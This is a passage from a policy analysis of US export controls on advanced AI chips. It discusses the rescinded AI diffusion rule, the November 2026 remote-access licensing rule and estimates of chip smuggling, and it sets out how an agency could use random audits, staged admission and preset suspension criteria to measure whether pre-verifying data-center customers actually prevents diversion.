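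In January 2025 the AI diffusion rule split this program into two statuses. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), "universal" status would have let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centers in most of the world under one authorization, provided they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and partner countries. "National" status would have covered specified locations up to a set size.

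In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, which also ended the Data Center Validated End-User program. BIS does not appear to have published any compliance results from the program.

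The rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026 and relies mainly on licenses and customer checks. An exporter needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed the limit. The exporter must also obtain information about the data center's checks on its own customers, including who owns them. If the data center can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes the exporter knows about the restricted use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. In the EU, by contrast, an unanswered consultation about an AEO clears the firm.

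Pre-verification still exists in narrower forms. Since July 2026, BIS has kept a list of recipients in the United Arab Emirates that can get AI chips without individual licenses. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* reports that the list covers Emirati government agencies, eight American companies and their subsidiaries, and the Emirati firms G42 and Core42. Approval for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days, after which they must become US companies or apply to stay on the list. Other private firms can apply to join through a process that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls undefined.

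The November rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients with American headquarters or parent companies. The exemption requires monthly reports to BIS. Katten says the recipients must submit them, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the supplier must. A headquarters' location is easy to check but is little evidence of who rents the computers.

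In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies identify customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, much as banks do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it does not seem to have issued a final rule.

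The new rule may not last either. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to advise that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and that the agency had supported a bill to extend its authority. That bill has passed the House but has not become law. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its powers, some of the customer checks could disappear, along with the records they generate.

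### How much diversion there is to prevent

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because analysts have to infer the number from partial evidence such as press reports and smugglers' own claims. Even if a scheme prevented half of all diversion, the next year's estimate might well fall inside the same range.

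One company can change such estimates substantially. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, runs data centers in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 120,000 chips. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

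Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent on elsewhere, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips left the country, according to WOKV's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Until those investigations produce findings, an analyst could reasonably count either none or a large number of the 120,000 as diverted.

A surge in chip imports may reflect smuggling, rental to Chinese customers or ordinary local demand, and trade statistics don't show which. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, but some of those chips probably stayed in the countries where they were declared. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centers, which seemed legal before November 2026.

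These estimates justify taking diversion seriously, but the agency would need its own baseline to judge a scheme. The estimates are too rough for that purpose, and they cover chips going to China by every route rather than the conduct of the customers the scheme would verify.

### Defining the harm and measuring it before launch

A scheme could keep chips in place but fail to control who uses them. Suppose a verified data center in Malaysia has 5,000 chips and secretly rents half of them to a company that can't legally buy any. Inspectors who count the chips will find all 5,000. The agency therefore has to define each harm separately and choose a measure for it.

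| Harm | What counts as a violation | What auditors could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | Chips leave the approved site without permission | Share of randomly chosen chips that auditors can't find |
| Hidden owners | A restricted company secretly owns or controls the customer | Share of randomly chosen customers whose declared ownership proves false |
| Resold access | The customer rents computing power to someone the rules exclude | Share of randomly chosen weeks with an undisclosed or restricted user |
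| Prohibited use | Someone uses the chips for a banned purpose | Share of the same weeks in which records show such a use |

The last two rows need to be checked regularly after a customer gets its chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if their owner starts using them to serve restricted companies. A customer that deserved approval in January may therefore be in violation by June without buying or moving any chips.

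The agency should take these measurements for perhaps a year before it relaxes any reviews. It could start with customers that already hold individual export licenses and agreed to inspections as a condition. Measuring only after the scheme starts would be too late, because customers will have changed their behavior to get in or in response to the lighter review.

Tracking devices could supply part of the baseline. According to The Tech Portal, the United States has hidden trackers in some AI chip shipments to catch diversion. Officials would learn most by putting them in randomly chosen shipments. If three of 300 tracked shipments were diverted, the estimated diversion rate would be 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. Officials would have to count separately any trackers that stopped transmitting, since a smuggler may have removed them or a battery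 may have died.

BIS could also learn from its own rule change. Data centers that already provide significant computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a license if they want to continue. Their applications should show how common such arrangements were among companies willing to admit to them. The companies that don't apply matter most for a baseline, so BIS would still have to audit some of them at random.

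### Random audits and staged admission

Once the scheme is running, auditors should check random samples of verified and unverified customers in the same way and to the same depth. If they check verified customers with a video call and everyone else with a site visit, they'll probably find more violations among unverified customers even if violations are no more common there. Where practical, auditors shouldn't know a customer's status until they have recorded their findings.

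With few customers, such a comparison may miss a real difference. Suppose 10 percent of unverified customers and 2 percent of verified ones are in violation. By the formula in the discussion of deterrence, auditors would need to check about 135 customers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 5 and 1 percent, they would need to check about 280 in each group. A scheme with 200 verified customers could therefore detect the larger gap in a year but would probably need more than a year to detect the smaller one.

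Even a clear gap would not show that verification caused it. To test that, the agency could admit customers in stages. If 200 customers pass the vetting, it could admit 100 of them by lottery right away and the rest a year later. Those who wait would still get chips through ordinary licenses. Auditors would check both groups before the lottery and again before the second group joins.

With 100 customers in each group, this design could detect changes in common problems but not in rare ones. Suppose 40 percent of these customers can't document who owns the companies they rent to. If membership cut that to 20 percent, the agency would need about 80 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the change. Detecting a fall in diversion from 1 to 0.5 percent of customers would take about 4,700 in each group. Staged admission could therefore show whether verified customers keep better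 records and check their own customers more carefully, but it probably wouldn't show whether they divert fewer chips.

Better records matter only if they make violations harder, and the agency would need separate evidence that they do. For example, it could check whether auditors later found restricted users more often at customers that had poor ownership records at the start.

### What a clean audit of 200 customers would show

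Suppose the scheme has 200 verified customers, and auditors check them all and find no violations. If the audits miss nothing, the agency knows that all 200 complied during the period it checked. But it wants to know how far it can trust such customers in future, including those it hasn't admitted yet.

By the 3/*n* rule, 200 clean results put the 95 percent upper bound on the underlying violation rate at about 1.5 percent. At that rate, the agency could expect three violators among the next 200 customers, and each might have thousands of chips.

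Real audits miss some violations, which weakens a clean result. If an audit detects only half of violations, the upper bound doubles to about 3 percent. Some of the 200 customers may also be in violation. If four were, the auditors would have a 1 in 16 chance of missing all four, so a clean result can't rule out four violators at the usual confidence level.

BIS expected ten applications in 2024, which would have provided much weaker evidence. Even if it had approved and audited all ten customers and found no problems, the underlying rate of problems could still have been as high as 26 percent.

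An agency can't easily find more customers to audit, but it can collect more information about each one. The table assumes that every check comes back clean and that auditors would have noticed any violation in whatever they checked.

| What auditors check | Number of checks | 95 percent upper bound | What that could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 200 | 1.5% of customers | 3 violators in the next 200 |
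| Chips chosen at random from the whole scheme | 3,000 | 0.1% of chips | 2,000 missing chips |
| Weeks of use chosen at random from all customers' records | 1,000 | 0.3% of weeks | 31 of the year's 10,400 customer-weeks |

The 2,000 H100s in the second row would have more than twice the computing power that now triggers the license requirement. Auditors would have to check about 7,900 chips to bring the bound down to 758.

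Auditors also have to spread their checks across sites. To save on travel, they might check 50 chips at each of 60 sites, which also makes 3,000 checks. But if a dishonest operator removes either all the chips at a site or none, then once auditors have found one chip there, checking the other 49 adds no information. The 3,000 checks are then only as informative as 60, so if the sites are about the same size, as many as 5 percent of the chips, or 100,000, could be missing. Remote checks that make chips confirm their own location could reduce the cost of covering more sites, if nobody could fake the replies.

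Checking weeks of use requires similar care. Suppose one customer secretly resells access for half the year. That is 26 of 10,400 customer-weeks, or 0.25 percent, which is within the bound in the last row. If auditors chose 1,000 weeks at random from the whole pool, they would have about a 7 percent chance of missing all 26. Choosing the same total as five random weeks from each customer's year would cut that chance to about 2.5 percent. Auditors shouldn't announce the weeks in advance or always pick the same season.

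The agency needs all of these samples, because a chip count can't reveal a hidden owner and usage records can't show that a crate of unopened servers has left the building. It should publish a separate bound for each harm, along with how likely the audits were to detect that harm.

### Testing the vetting and following the saved reviews

Audits examine customers the agency has already admitted. To find out how often it admits bad applicants, the agency could have independent testers submit fictitious applications, some with a hidden problem such as false ownership details and some without. Only a few senior officials would know about the tests, and the testers would receive no chips.

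Suppose testers submit 50 applications with a hidden problem and reviewers stop 40. The estimated detection rate is 80 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could be from about 66 to 90 percent. Testers would also need to submit applications with no problem, because reviewers could stop every bad one by rejecting everybody.

Tests of the vetting probably overstate how often it would catch well-prepared attackers, because a real front company may have years of genuine business that testers would struggle to imitate. The detection rate would still be useful for comparing reviewers or seeing whether a new ownership check had improved the vetting. The agency should publish the overall rate and keep the methods secret.

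This kind of test needs written approval criteria, and the UAE list could be improved in this respect. BIS decides each application case by case and considers the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, but testers can't tell whether a reviewer made a mistake if nobody has specified what counts as adequate.

The agency should also record how it uses the staff time the scheme saves. By the break-even arithmetic, a scheme that doesn't redirect that time to checking other customers loses security unless it deters enough violations. Suppose each of the 200 customers used to need ten license reviews a year, and each review took a day. Verification would save 2,000 days of work a year. But if initial vetting takes eight days per customer and checking each customer's two annual reports takes another two days, running the scheme would use all 2,000 days in the first year. In later years,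 the agency would have 1,600 days a year to spend on other customers.

To show that it did so, it would log how many reviews it did of unverified customers, how many hours each took and what each found. It should choose some of the extra reviews at random. Otherwise, a rise in the number of problems found could mean either that reviewers had got better at picking suspicious customers or that they had simply looked at more of them.

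### Incidents, suspensions and approval times

To avoid CTPAT's record-keeping problems, a compute scheme could keep one log for all customers from the first day and define an incident the same way for each of them. Every entry would have to give the harm, the number of chips involved, how officials discovered the incident, who was at fault and what the agency decided.

The log also needs denominators, and more than one, as these invented figures show.

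| | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 200 | 400 |
| Chips held | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Diversion incidents | 6 | 6 |
| Incidents per 100 customers | 3 | 1.5 |
| Incidents per 100,000 chips | 0.3 | 3 |
| Chips diverted | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Share of chips diverted | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Verified customers look twice as bad as unverified ones per customer and ten times better per chip. The last row is the most relevant to how much computing power is diverted, and verified customers do twice as well on that measure. They still account for most of the diverted chips because they have most of the chips. An agency that chose its measure after seeing the results could defend or condemn the same scheme, so it should choose beforehand.

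The 2024 program would have produced good denominators, since approved data centers had to report twice a year on their inventories, their customers and how the chips were used. The monthly reports under the new rule may provide similar figures for the five countries it covers, but only for American-owned recipients. A fair comparison also needs these figures for all other recipients.

Definitions also have to stay fixed. BIS now maintains that a 2023 control has always covered data centers that mainly serve restricted companies remotely, and that companies in violation should report themselves. If many do, recorded violations will jump in 2027 even if behavior has improved. BIS could handle this by counting incidents under both the old and new readings for a year or two.

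When a verified customer violates the scheme's rules, the agency should publish the customer's name, the date and the type of violation. There is a precedent for publishing status changes. BIS said the 2024 program would list approved data centers by name and location in the export regulations. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published in the Federal Register, included removals from the wider Validated End-User program. But a firm can leave such a program because it has closed a site or no longer needs the status, so a removal without a stated reason is poor evidence of enforcement. If an investigation is still under way, the agency could publish the suspension at once and the reason later.

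Approvals of Gulf companies have been less open. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, each for up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors. The department told the press it would keep monitoring compliance, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). People familiar with the agreements declined to describe the specific security conditions, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The conditions may be strict, but outsiders who haven't seen them can't judge whether the companies comply.

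The agency should keep approval times out of any measure of security and report them separately, because it could shorten them just as much by approving everybody without checking. Cutting the wait for chips from 90 days to 10 would still benefit verified customers and their suppliers, and it might help security indirectly by persuading more customers to accept audits.

### Findings that would end the scheme

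Officials who have spent years building a program will find reasons to continue it. They should therefore decide before launch which results would make them suspend it, and publish the list. For the 200 customers in the example, the list might be:

1. Auditors find violations at five or more verified customers in a year.
2. Random samples show that verified customers divert at least as large a share of their chips as unverified ones do.
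3. Reviewers approve more than a third of the fictitious applicants with hidden problems.
4. The agency completes fewer than nine-tenths of its planned random audits.

An agency can calculate how often a limit on violators would lead it to the wrong decision. Suppose, for example, that it audits 200 customers, considers a violation rate of 1 percent tolerable, and shuts the scheme down if it finds five or more violators. If the audits detect every violation and the true rate is 1 percent, the agency would shut down a tolerable scheme about 5 percent of the time. If the true rate is 4 percent, it would shut the scheme down about 90 percent of the time. Lowering the limit to two violators would catch a bad scheme more reliably, but it would also shut down a tolerable one more often than not.

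The agency should limit the number of missing chips as well as the number of violators, because one customer with 100,000 chips could do more harm than 50 small ones. The second condition also needs a minimum sample size, since a comparison of ten customers with ten others would mostly reflect luck.

The fourth condition guards against a scheme in which no failures are found because nobody checks for them. CBP's experience suggests this is a realistic danger. Without enough staff to do the audits, the agency won't have the evidence to justify lighter reviews.

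Suspension wouldn't have to punish honest customers. They could go back to applying for individual licenses, as unverified customers do, while the agency investigated.

### Who could hold the data

No single organization has everything the evaluation needs. BIS has license applications and reports. Chip suppliers know what they sold and must keep records of data centers' customer checks under the new rule. Cloud companies know which accounts used which machines. Foreign governments may know what crossed their borders. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* reports that Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for American AI chips entering or leaving the country. Its trade minister has since announced that data centers must disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

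BIS would be convenient for matching these records, but it would be assessing its own decisions. GAO has long experience of auditing CTPAT and can examine federal records, but it has no general power over private companies abroad. An independent auditor might be better. Each customer's approval would require it to give the auditor access, and the auditor would report its results to both BIS and GAO. Customers shouldn't choose or pay the auditor directly.

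Trade secrecy and local laws would limit what the auditor could collect. A record of how a company uses its chips can reveal when it is training a new model and how large the model is. A cloud provider's customer list would be valuable to its competitors. Some countries' privacy or banking laws may forbid a data center to hand over names, and the 2024 program made an exception for applicants who faced a legal prohibition. An honest customer and one with something to hide could both invoke such a law, so the auditor should record every refusal and report how many chips it covers.

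For most purposes, the auditor wouldn't need to see what a customer was computing. To check for resold access, it could compare the accounts that paid for compute in a sample of weeks with the declared customer list. It would need more intrusive access only to investigate accounts that didn't match.

In a scheme this small, published results might also identify individual customers. If the agency reported that auditors had found one violation in Brazil, anyone in the industry might know which customer it was. The agency could instead publish totals for the whole scheme every year and break them down by country only after several years. But US export law generally keeps licensing information confidential, so officials would need to establish what they may publish before admitting anyone, and have customers agree to it when they apply.

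### Claims that would remain untestable

Even with all these records, nobody could count the restricted companies that considered applying and gave up. The agency could see whether the number of suspicious applications fell, but a fall might also mean that applicants had become better at looking innocent.

It also couldn't easily show that the scheme reduced the total computing power available to restricted companies. A company that can't get access through a verified customer might use an unverified one, buy smuggled chips, or rent from a data center in the United States, which the text of the new rule doesn't cover, according to National Law Review. Uncertainty about smuggling alone is larger than most plausible effects of a scheme.

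Auditors also can't estimate how many owners have hidden themselves in a way nobody has thought of, because tests only measure how often auditors detect the kinds of deception that testers came up with.

Some prohibited uses would leave no visible trace either. The new rule covers a permitted customer that trains a model for a restricted company. The computing records might look the same whether the customer kept the model or sent it to someone else, and a private agreement between the two companies might be the only evidence. An agency could fairly report that it found no such arrangements in its sample, but the data would fall well short of showing that there were none.

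If the worry is that someone will use a verified customer's computing power to help cause a catastrophe, years without a catastrophe would be little evidence that the vetting works, just as they are little evidence that CTPAT works.

### Launching before the evidence exists

Supporters of a scheme could object that this plan asks for evidence that only a running scheme can produce, since nobody can audit verified customers before there are any. Meanwhile, legitimate buyers would wait for licenses, and reviewers would spend time on well-known companies instead of looking into obscure ones. Case-by-case licensing hasn't been shown to meet these standards either. If regulators require proof only for the new approach, then whatever the faults of the old one, it will continue by default.

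These are good reasons to start a trial, but they don't justify starting without a baseline or at full scale. The baseline audits, the common incident log and the test applications can begin under the present licensing system, and would also show how well that system works. If officials give customers benefits first and leave measurement for later, as CTPAT did with its members, no later evaluation can recover the missing data.

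Lighter treatment is also hard to withdraw, because customers will make investments that depend on it and have a strong interest in keeping it. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires after 270 days unless they meet a further condition. A trial could similarly put an expiry date on every customer's approval and make renewal depend on audit results. It could also limit how many chips each customer may receive until the agency has completed a set number of audits.

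How much the agency should risk depends on what it is giving access to. Egan and Heim observe that a cloud provider can suspend a customer's access at any time. If a cloud customer was verified by mistake, the provider can cut it off the day the mistake is discovered, although the customer keeps whatever it has already trained. A government that discovers it has sent 10,000 chips to the wrong company may never get them back. The case for learning by doing is therefore much stronger for rented computing power than for exported chips, and an agency could sensibly test pre-verification on cloud customers first.
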